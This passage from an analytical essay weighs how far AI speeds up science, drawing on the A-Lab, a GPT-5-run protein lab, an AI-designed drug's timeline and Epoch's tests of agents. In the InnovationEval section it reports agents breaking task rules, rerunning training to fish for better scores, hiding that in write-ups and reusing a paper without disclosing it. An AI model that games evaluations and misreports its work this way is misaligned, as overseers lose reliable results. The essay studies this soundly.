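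Hardly any of this judgement is tacit. Leeman and colleagues explained it in print, and ruling out known materials first is standard advice in the field. The developers left it out of the programs, much as Cyc's staff left out the rule that a statue has to keep its shape. Such a gap is easy to fill once somebody notices it, but outsiders found this one by reading the published data.

Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, replied in December 2023 with more data that he said confirmed the results. Chemistry World reports that he had "no doubt" that a human could analyse the samples better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do by itself. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues' formal *Author Correction* (2026) came more than two years after the paper. They explain that by "novel" they had meant "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science".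 They had reanalysed the patterns by hand, and outside reviewers had checked the work. The reanalysis confirmed 36 of 40 compounds, but X-rays alone could not settle the other four. They also removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. The paper's title now says "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

The critics were therefore right about novelty. The claim that the A-Lab made most of its targets has survived, but with a generous definition of success. The corrected paper also counts disordered versions of a target, and by the critics' standard many of those are compounds that were already known.

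Ceder's group has since automated part of the missing judgement. Its program Dara tries combinations of up to five known compounds and lists every combination that fits the pattern well (Fei, McDermott and colleagues, *Dara*, 2025). If there are several, an expert or a further measurement has to decide between them. Fei and colleagues point out that a wrong identification may do more harm in an automated laboratory than in an ordinary one, because the program that plans the next experiment relies on the identification and may handle the mistake less well than a human expert would.

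### GPT-5 and a laboratory of robot carts

The A-Lab combined several specialised programs. In a 2025 project, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks instead had a general language model, GPT-5, plan experiments aimed at making cell-free protein synthesis cheaper. This method produces proteins without growing living cells, by mixing DNA, the contents of broken-open bacteria (lysate) and a few dozen other ingredients. The test protein glows green, so a machine can measure the yield from the brightness.

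In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe six rounds of experiments over six months. In each round, GPT-5 designed plates with 384 small wells, robots filled and incubated them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next plates. Altogether the laboratory tested about 36,000 mixtures. The cost of a gram of protein fell from $698, the best published figure, to $422, and the yield rose from 2.4 to 3.04 grams per litre.

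The cost per gram is the cost of a litre of the mixture divided by the yield. The old recipe cost $1,676 a litre, and the new one, calculated from the new figures, cost about $1,283. At the old yield, the cheaper mixture would have brought the cost per gram to about $535, so cheaper ingredients and the higher yield each account for roughly half of the saving.

How much of this GPT-5 achieved is less clear. Lysate and DNA make up more than 90 percent of the old recipe's cost, and the new one uses less of both. But Ginkgo's staff wrote the robots' instructions, which put the same reduced amounts of lysate and DNA into every reaction. GPT-5 varied the other ingredients, and it probably contributed by finding mixtures that gave a high yield even with less lysate and DNA.

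The biggest improvement came in the fourth round, after several simultaneous changes that nobody tested separately. GPT-5 had gained internet access, data analysis software, more detailed measurements and the paper that described the previous record. The staff had also switched to a different DNA design and a better way of preparing the lysate.

GPT-5 did show some chemical insight before that round. In its notes, it suggested several ingredients that turned out to be important in the record recipe, including ribose and potassium phosphate. The paper with that recipe appeared only six days before GPT-5's release, so the model was almost certainly not trained on it, though older papers may have contained hints.

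GPT-5 also made few serious mistakes. A separate program rejected designs that the robots could not carry out, and only two of the 480 plates that the laboratory ran in the six main rounds had basic flaws. In one case, GPT-5 converted nanolitres to microlitres by dividing by a million instead of a thousand, so every well on the plate contained only two kinds of sugar and no protein formed.

### What the robots could handle

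Each cart in Ginkgo's laboratory holds one instrument, such as a liquid dispenser, an incubator or a plate reader. Robot arms and a track move plates between the carts. This works well because all the plates have the same shape and nearly every step consists of moving liquid, waiting or measuring light.

People did the less standard work. They grew the bacteria, broke them open, and ordered the DNA from a contractor. They also mixed, loaded and unloaded the ingredients, and bought some of the new ones GPT-5 proposed. At first, identical wells gave very different results, a problem GPT-5 recorded in its notes. Staff manually identified the solutions that were too concentrated for the dispenser or formed solid particles, and changed them. After that, typical variation within a plate fell to 17 percent. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that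 the practical details still need experienced operators.

Powders are harder to handle than liquids because they differ in density, hardness and how well they flow. The A-Lab's robots could weigh and mix them, move them in and out of furnaces, and flatten them for the X-ray machine. People filled the ingredient bottles, cleaned the sample holders and dealt with breakdowns. Over a year and a half, the hardware failed about 3.9 percent of the time, averaged over the three stations. If that is the risk for each sample at each station, about one sample in nine needed help.

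The A-Lab also worked in open air, so its developers had to leave out materials that react with air. It could not regrind and reheat a sample, which is a routine way to complete a slow reaction. Slow reactions caused 11 of its 17 failures. When people reground some of the failed samples and heated them to higher temperatures, two more targets formed.

In both laboratories, engineers had arranged the work around a few standard containers and a fixed series of steps. An ordinary research laboratory changes its procedures often and may use apparatus that exists nowhere else. A robot arm that moves plates would not help to hang a sapphire crystal from a greased thread. These examples are one and three years old, so robots may be able to do more now.

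### Handling time and the experiment's own time

In the A-Lab, mixing the powders takes nine minutes and the X-ray scan takes eight, but heating samples to 900 °C, for example, takes about seven hours, not counting cooling. The furnace takes about 140 minutes to reach 300 °C, because warming slowly gives some ingredients time to react before they evaporate. It takes another 40 minutes to reach 900 °C and then stays at that temperature for four hours.

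Automation shortens the handling of samples and lets the laboratory run at night. Berkeley Lab's *Meet the Autonomous Lab of the Future* (2023) says the A-Lab can process 50 to 100 times as many samples as a human. Its four furnaces hold 32 samples at once, so it gets many results from each seven-hour wait. The wait is hard to shorten. Szymanski and colleagues had already chosen a short heating time, and think longer heating would have given purer products.

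GPT-5's reactions usually took 20 hours, so six rounds add up to five days, but the project took six months. The laboratory could not run all of a round's plates at once, and Smith and colleagues do not say how the rest of the time was divided, but reaction time clearly did not determine how long the project took. Better robots and quicker preparation could have made it much shorter.

Much of biology is slower. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* gives examples such as breeding mice with the right genes, which takes many months, and waiting for diseases that appear only when the animals are old. Institutions also cause many delays. Grants take 12 to 18 months from application to award, and approvals for work with animals or people often take months.

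Blekhman also describes Capable, a San Francisco company that says it can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. To do this, it built its own mouse facility, got its procedures approved in advance and kept vets on standby. Blekhman concludes that the speed came from reorganising the laboratory, not from AI. That is probably right, but a faster laboratory also makes AI more useful. If tests take a day instead of three months, people spend a much larger share of the total time designing the next drug, and AI can shorten the design time.

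### Rentosertib, from target to expected approval

Drug development shows how much of a long project AI can shorten. Insilico Medicine used AI to develop rentosertib for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Patients typically live two to four years after diagnosis.

*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how a program ranked possible target proteins using data from patients' tissue, networks of interacting genes, and scientific text. Researchers limited it to certain kinds of protein that a small molecule could reach and that few people had studied for this purpose. It ranked TNIK first. Another program then designed molecules to fit a pocket in TNIK, and chemists made and tested some of them. The whole process took about 18 months.

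After that, Insilico's head Alex Zhavoronkov told journalists, "you're moving with the speed of traffic". The later dates below come from the company's plan, as reported in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026).

| Step | Dates | Months | Did AI shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target and designing the drug | End of 2019 to mid-2021 | 18 | Yes |
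| Further safety tests, early trials and preparation | Mid-2021 to September 2026 | 63 | Little sign of it |
| Recruiting 320 patients for Phase 3 | September 2026 to November 2028 | 26 | No |
| Treating the last patient for a year | To November 2029 | 12 | No |
| Analysing results and applying for approval | To March 2030 | 4 | Perhaps slightly |
| Regulators' review | To September 2030 | 6 | No |

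The total is 129 months, or almost 11 years, and the step that AI clearly shortened takes up 18 of them. If that step would have taken three times as long without AI, the whole project would have taken 165 months, so AI made it about 1.3 times as fast. Doing the step instantly would save only another 18 months.

The early trials were small. Phase 1 tested the drug's safety in 78 healthy people. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes the next trial, in which 71 patients took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that the amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the highest-dose group and fell by 20.3 in the placebo group. But with about 18 people in each group, the plausible ranges were wide and overlapped, running from 10.9 to 185.9 millilitres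 for the drug and from −116.1 to 75.6 for the placebo.

Insilico then skipped the larger Phase 2 trial that often comes next and went straight to Phase 3 in China, according to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*. Skipping that trial saved time, but it was a business decision, and it makes the Phase 3 trial riskier.

Finding patients takes 26 months, more than half of the four years from the start of Phase 3 in September 2026 to the expected approval. The company expects to need about 50 hospitals, so each will recruit roughly one patient every four months. If 200 hospitals recruited at the same rate, finding patients would take six or seven months. More hospitals would cost more, and they would need to find enough patients with this fairly rare disease, but biology doesn't cause this delay. Adding hospitals would not shorten the year of treatment.

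AI could also help by choosing drugs that are more likely to work. Ren and colleagues note that a badly chosen target often leads to failure in Phase 2, years later. If AI chose better targets, companies would run fewer failed trials for each successful drug, even if every trial took as long as it does now. A single drug that has not yet finished Phase 3 can't show whether this is happening.

### How far scientists can avoid the wait

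Simulation works best for deciding what to test. Leeman and colleagues mention that Google DeepMind has predicted up to 2.2 million new stable crystals. At the A-Lab's rate of 57 targets in 17 days, one laboratory would need about 1,800 years to try them all. Researchers have to choose which compounds to try, and calculations help them rule out those that would fall apart.

The calculations can also be wrong. The A-Lab tried to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆ and always got LaMnO₃ instead, a well-known material that the database listed as very unstable. A target's calculated stability was not clearly related to whether the A-Lab succeeded in making it, but the range was narrow because nearly all the targets were calculated to be stable. The calculations also left out the random arrangement of atoms that caused most of the dispute about novelty.

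Similarly, Insilico's program designed some molecules that bound TNIK tightly, as intended, but in laboratory tests liver enzymes broke them down too fast and they barely dissolved in water. Chemists had to improve them over further rounds. The researchers also simulated switching off the TNIK gene in patients' cells, which supported their choice of target, but they still tested the drug in animals and then in people.

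Scientists can also avoid waiting by measuring something that responds sooner than the result they care about. Twelve weeks of lung measurements, for example, are much quicker than waiting to see whether patients live longer. But relying on the quicker measurement can lead scientists to choose wrongly, even in simple chemistry. Smith and colleagues retested their best mixtures in larger tubes, which people filled by hand and which let more oxygen reach the reaction. Of the six mixtures they list, the one that produced the cheapest protein in tubes had the lowest yield in the small wells, 0.29 grams per litre against 3.04 in the tubes. A laboratory that had looked only at the wells might have discarded it. The green protein they measured was also a stand-in for other proteins. When they used one of the six mixtures to make 12 others, only half were made in large enough amounts to show up in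 a standard test.

A laboratory can choose a stand-in because it is convenient. A reader's comment under Blekhman's essay gives an example from Robin, an AI system that proposed a treatment for an eye disease. Robin suggested testing the treatment with fragments of real light-sensing cells and freshly prepared retinal cells. The laboratory instead used beads and a standard cell line, which were quicker and easier to get.

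Lila Sciences, a company that builds automated laboratories, plans to run thousands of experiments in parallel so that each wait produces more results. Its head told Brodsky, in *The scientific sprint*, that it had found new catalysts for making hydrogen in four months and that experts had expected this to take a decade, though the comparison is the company's own. GPT-5 could also test thousands of mixtures in one round, but it could not design the next round until the results were available.

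Zhavoronkov ultimately aims to treat ageing itself, but waiting to see whether a drug lengthens life would take decades. Insilico therefore uses "ageing clocks", which estimate a person's biological age from chemical marks on DNA or from proteins in the blood. The Phase 3 trial will also collect protein data. If drugs that slow these clocks also lengthen life, a trial could take only a year or two. But researchers would first have to show that they do, by following treated people long enough to see how long they live.

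## How AI agents compare with scientists on whole research projects

Much research can be done without laboratory work or patients. Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, works almost entirely on computers. Its staff collect data, run experiments on language models and write up the results. AI could in principle speed up nearly all of this work, because it doesn't involve waiting for physical processes such as the growth of a cell culture. But in November 2026, Epoch gave six recent models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard for employees on any task.

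### Epoch's attempt to automate its own jobs

In an essay for Epoch AI, researcher Anson Ho proposed picking tasks that people regularly do at work and repeatedly testing how well AI does them. He had tried this alone in February, and the models failed all of his own tasks, though he expected that to change by the end of the decade.

Epoch then extended the test to other people's jobs. In the October round, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each task had a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet, and a model's score was the share of those requirements it met. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a score of 100 percent would mean Epoch could leave the task to AI.

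Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the October round with an average of 65 percent each. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the November round, which tested their successors. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65, and people again marked the work by hand. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as an outside contractor would, but still fell below the standard for employees.

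A model that scores 65 percent may have met the easier requirements, so the score does not mean it has done two thirds of the job. In October, for example, the models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run. An employee also has to find which parts of the work are wrong. If checking and repairing it takes half as long as doing it from scratch, the AI makes that employee at most twice as fast.

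No model passed any task, but this is slightly weaker evidence against the models than it seems. Epoch removes tasks that AI has mastered, so its list will always consist mostly of tasks that models fail. For example, it dropped a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. Epoch's staff now partly automate that step.

In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. GPT-6 Astra had already shown this last problem in October, when it ran a pilot experiment on other language models. It set the token budget, the limit on how much text each model could produce, too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the tested models could do.

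The models did worse at picking up a style from examples than at well-defined work such as programming. Fable 5.1 saw many of Epoch's graphics before designing one, but still produced a graph cluttered with far too much information. Epoch's designer made a simple chart from the same brief.

The models also preferred their own output to better human work. This undermines the strategy of improving on a weak first attempt by making many drafts and keeping the best one. A thousand copies of a model can easily produce a thousand drafts, but if the model cannot tell which is best, someone else has to read them all.

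### Level on one scale and 17 points apart on another

Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched that score within days.

The index gives each model a single capability number, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a steepness, a. Epoch chooses these numbers so that the formula

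expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

comes as close as possible to the scores that models actually got. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it. Since one number has to cover every subject, a model that is better at mathematics can tie with one that is better at programming.

The previous pair of models did differ in this way. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts GPT-6 Astra at 166 overall and Fable 5.1 at 164. On a version of the index that covers only software engineering, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164.

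Benchmarks also leave out much of what Epoch's staff do. Most contain clearly stated problems whose answers are easy to mark, and developers sometimes train models to do well on them. In a research task at Epoch, staff also have to work out what would count as a good answer and decide which results a reader needs to know about. Two models that are equally good at solving stated problems can differ at these other steps. GPT-6.2 Astra scores several points higher on the index than GPT-6 Astra did, but both averaged 65 percent on Epoch's work.

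Some of the 17-point gap may be luck. If 11 tasks count equally and a model scores zero on one where it would normally get 80 percent, its average falls by about 7 points. The more robust result is that models near the top of the index still fall short of ordinary professional work. Ethan Mollick, who used Fable 5.2 before its release, similarly describes it in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) as often expert but well behind people at some parts of many tasks. He adds that these shortcomings are no longer simple errors or made-up facts, which makes them harder to describe.

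### An attempt to rediscover a training method

Most of Epoch's tasks cover only part of a research project. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test called InnovationEval that covers a whole project, from having an idea to writing up the result. It also tests rediscovery. The agents had to invent a technique for improving a language model after its basic training, and Epoch compared their results with those of a recent paper that the agents had never seen. That paper introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

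Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 hours on GPUs, the chips used to train AI, which is enough to run eight GPUs for about 16 days. They also had a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access.

On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's improvement. But its method made training much slower, and part of the gain came from breaking the task's rules. After Owen and Bye corrected for both, 15 percent remained, which seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

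Both agents overstated their results. When they stopped making progress, they trained nearly identical models over and over and kept the best scores. Training involves chance, so this makes a useless method look good. If scores typically vary by one point from run to run, the best of ten runs will beat the average by about 1.5 points even if the method hasn't improved. The agents understood this, and Fable 5 described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (versions of a model saved during training). Its write-up mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them.

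The write-ups also explained in detail mechanisms that did very little, and barely credited the earlier work the agents had drawn on. Anyone using the results would have had to check each one.

Newer models came out before the study was finished, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, but did not disclose this. Fable 5.1 also started to build SDPO but stopped after several experiments produced poor results. Fable 5 attempted the task with access to the full text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result, so having the right idea was not enough to reproduce it.

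The comparison is a demanding one because Owen and Bye picked a paper that had succeeded, while many other attempts fail and are never written up. A good human researcher chosen at random and given 3,000 GPU-hours might not have matched SDPO either. This could excuse the agents' failure to invent something as good, but not their failure to rebuild SDPO from the paper.

### Kosmos and the statements that held up

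Edison Scientific, a company that makes AI tools for research, took a different approach with Kosmos, a system it described in November 2025. A person gives Kosmos a dataset and a broad objective, and it works for up to 12 hours as follows:

1. Several agents analyse the data at the same time, while others search the literature.
2. They add what they find to a shared, structured record, which Edison calls a world model.
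3. Kosmos uses the record to decide what to look into next, and starts another cycle.
4. At the end it writes reports in which every statement refers to a piece of code or a published paper.

The shared record is meant to keep the system from losing track of its purpose after too many steps, as earlier systems did. An average run involves about 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers.

Independent scientists checked 102 statements from three of these reports and found 79 percent of them accurate. Accuracy was about 85 percent for statements based on data analysis, 82 percent for statements about the literature, and only 58 percent for statements that combined evidence into an interpretation. Kosmos was therefore least reliable on interpretations, which are harder for readers to check than calculations because judging them takes expertise.

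If a conclusion depends on five such statements and their errors are independent, all five will be right only about 31 percent of the time. However, the references make errors easier to find than in the InnovationEval write-ups.

Scientists who worked with Edison estimated that one long run of Kosmos did as much as six months of their own research. A figure like this would support Amodei's forecast, but the scientists were estimating how long people would have taken to do the same analyses, many of which they might never have started. Edison acknowledged that Kosmos often pursues patterns that are statistically significant but scientifically irrelevant.

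Kosmos produced results that scientists valued. Edison presented seven discoveries. Three matched findings that human teams had already made but that Kosmos had not accessed during its run, and the other four were new. People chose the datasets and objectives, and Kosmos ran no physical experiments. It also relied on models that are now more than a year old.

### Recognising an advance and predicting one

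A researcher who plans a project has to guess which approaches will work. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested this ability with a set of questions called CUSP. They collected 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026, in eight disciplines, and turned them into four kinds of question:

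- Will researchers achieve this by a given date?
- Which of four approaches will make it possible?
- How would you solve this problem?
- In which month will the result appear?

They tested six models on these. The table shows how the newest, GPT-5.4, did on advances that came after its knowledge cutoff.

| Task | GPT-5.4 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 49% | 50% |
| Choosing among four approaches | 79% | 25% |
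| Proposing a solution | 5.0 out of 10 | – |
| Predicting the date | 9.5 months too late on average | – |

The other five models also scored close to chance on the yes-or-no questions. Wu and colleagues conclude that models reason well about existing science but are poor at predicting what comes next.

In one of the yes-or-no questions, GPT-5.4 had to predict whether researchers would show by December 2025 that a certain kind of opioid drug strengthens the effect of morphine and fentanyl in mice without making breathing or heart problems worse. It wrongly answered no, reasoning that such a specific finding was unlikely to appear by then. It also wrongly answered yes to another version of the question, in which the drug did not strengthen or prolong pain relief.

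Its reasoning on the first question was sensible, because most narrow claims about what researchers will show by a certain date turn out to be false. This rule fails on CUSP because the test's designers started from published findings and then altered some of them. An opioid specialist might do little better on the question.

GPT-5.4 got 50 percent of the yes-or-no questions right for advances from before its cutoff, which its training data could have included. It did no better on these than on later advances, so the difficulty of forecasting alone cannot explain a low score. The model may not have remembered the findings, or the altered versions may have been too similar to the real ones.

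A guess that requires no knowledge of science can score relatively well on the date questions. The advances span 27 months, with February 2025 in the middle. If the advances were spread evenly, answering February 2025 every time would score about 0.55 on Wu and colleagues' scale, where 1 means the exact month. The best model on these questions, LLaMA 3.3, scored 0.50, and it came last at choosing among approaches.

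The other two tasks are more informative about research. When models had to propose their own solutions, they wrote plausible ones that rarely resembled what scientists went on to do. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 only 3.3 out of 10 for similarity to the real method, compared with 2.2 for the much older GPT-4o. The score for specific detail rose more, from 2.9 for GPT-4o to 6.2 for GPT-5.4. Models had improved much more at writing a convincing plan than at finding the one that worked. The models' plans might also have worked, but nobody tried them.

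Of the tasks, choosing among four approaches is the most like picking an experiment, and the models did well at it. Suppose a laboratory has four approaches and knows that one will work. If it tries them in random order, it needs 2.5 attempts on average. If it starts with GPT-5.4's choice, which is right 79 percent of the time, and tries the rest at random, it needs about 1.4. That reduction corresponds to an r of about 1.8 in the extended bottleneck formula, well below the 5 that would bring the overall speed-up close to tenfold. A real laboratory also doesn't know whether the right approach is on its list.

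Models can learn to make such comparisons better. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes small models trained on pairs of research ideas with known results. They matched or beat much larger models without this training at predicting which idea in a pair would do better. But all the ideas came from research on language processing, where public leaderboards record how well each method did. Few sciences have such clear records of results, and the researchers have not yet shown that their models improve the choice of ideas in a real project.

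### How fast agents are improving

Between October and November, the best score on Epoch's tasks rose from 65 to 82 percent. Mantell and Stewart give a similar example from Slay the Spire, a strategy video game in which players make a long series of choices with lasting consequences. Within six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning more than 90 percent of runs at its basic difficulty.

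OpenAI has published figures on its own research, reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). Without human help, its agents complete 46 percent of research tasks that take two to four hours. They succeed 79 percent of the time when checking on training runs, but fail 75 percent of complex programming tasks that involve the software for running trained models. OpenAI says people are still central to its work, although some of its researchers use up to $23,000 worth of computing a day on coding agents.

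In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic based the estimate on its own models' ratings of the work.

A Claude model may well overstate how much Claude contributed, since Epoch found that models ranked their own output above better human work. The increase is harder to dismiss than the level, because the same bias would also have raised the February ratings, as long as the judging model and its instructions stayed the same.

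AI's share of research work also depends on whether one counts tasks or hours. Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated how far current models automate each one, on a scale from 0 to 5. A model that leads a quarter of the tasks on such a list might account for a tenth of the hours or for half of them, and the speed-up depends on the hours. If Claude led work that used to take 26 percent of the company's time, and did it instantly, the bottleneck formula would give an overall speed-up of 1.35. The actual effect could be larger, since Claude presumably also helps with work that people lead.

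Anthropic's estimate and the InnovationEval result are compatible. When an AI leads a piece of work under supervision, somebody has chosen the goal and will notice if the result is wrong. The agents in InnovationEval had a goal but no supervisor, and they ended up trying to get high scores by chance.

### Missing judgement, missing tools and missing time

More time or better access would fix some of these failures. The agents in InnovationEval could not search the literature, as human researchers normally do. An employee at Epoch also knows things that aren't in the task description, such as what readers complained about last month. An agent with access to the organisation's messages and meetings could learn much of this. In Collins's terms, this is relational knowledge, which people could write down but haven't.

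GPT-6 Astra's token budget mistake is different, because the model had all the information it needed. An experienced researcher who saw a fifth of an experiment's runs return nothing would suspect the equipment before announcing a discovery. This is professional common sense, like the suspicion a chemist would have felt on seeing identical X-ray patterns at the A-Lab. It can be taught as a rule, such as "check for empty results first", but there are a great many such rules, and Cyc's staff never finished writing theirs.

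Agents may rely on their first attempts because the people paying for their computing want them to finish soon, or because developers trained them to do so. But 3,000 GPU-hours did not lead Fable 5 or Sol to anything new, so a larger budget does not reliably help an agent that cannot tell which of its ideas are worth pursuing. Extra time is much more useful when the agent can check its own progress, as with a proof in Lean.

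Both agents knew they were fishing for good scores, so the problem was not a lack of knowledge or common sense. Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the task was meant to achieve. Human scientists do this too, when they run many analyses and publish the one that worked. Better training or stricter checks might stop it, but making an agent honest about having no result would not help it find one.

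Judging novelty, choosing a clear chart and picking out the main finding look most like research judgement. Mentors teach these skills by commenting on successive drafts, and few of those comments are published. The models in Epoch's test had examples of good work to imitate, but no explanation of why the staff had rejected everything else. An organisation that kept its drafts and the comments on them could use both to train a model.

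Knowing when to persist may be the hardest of these skills to learn, because a good idea implemented with a bug can produce the same poor results as a bad idea. Even Einstein and Grossmann gave up too early when they dropped their nearly correct equations. Fable 5.1 abandoned SDPO after several negative experiments, although the method works and the model had probably read the paper describing it. A researcher who trusted the paper would have looked for a bug in their own code.
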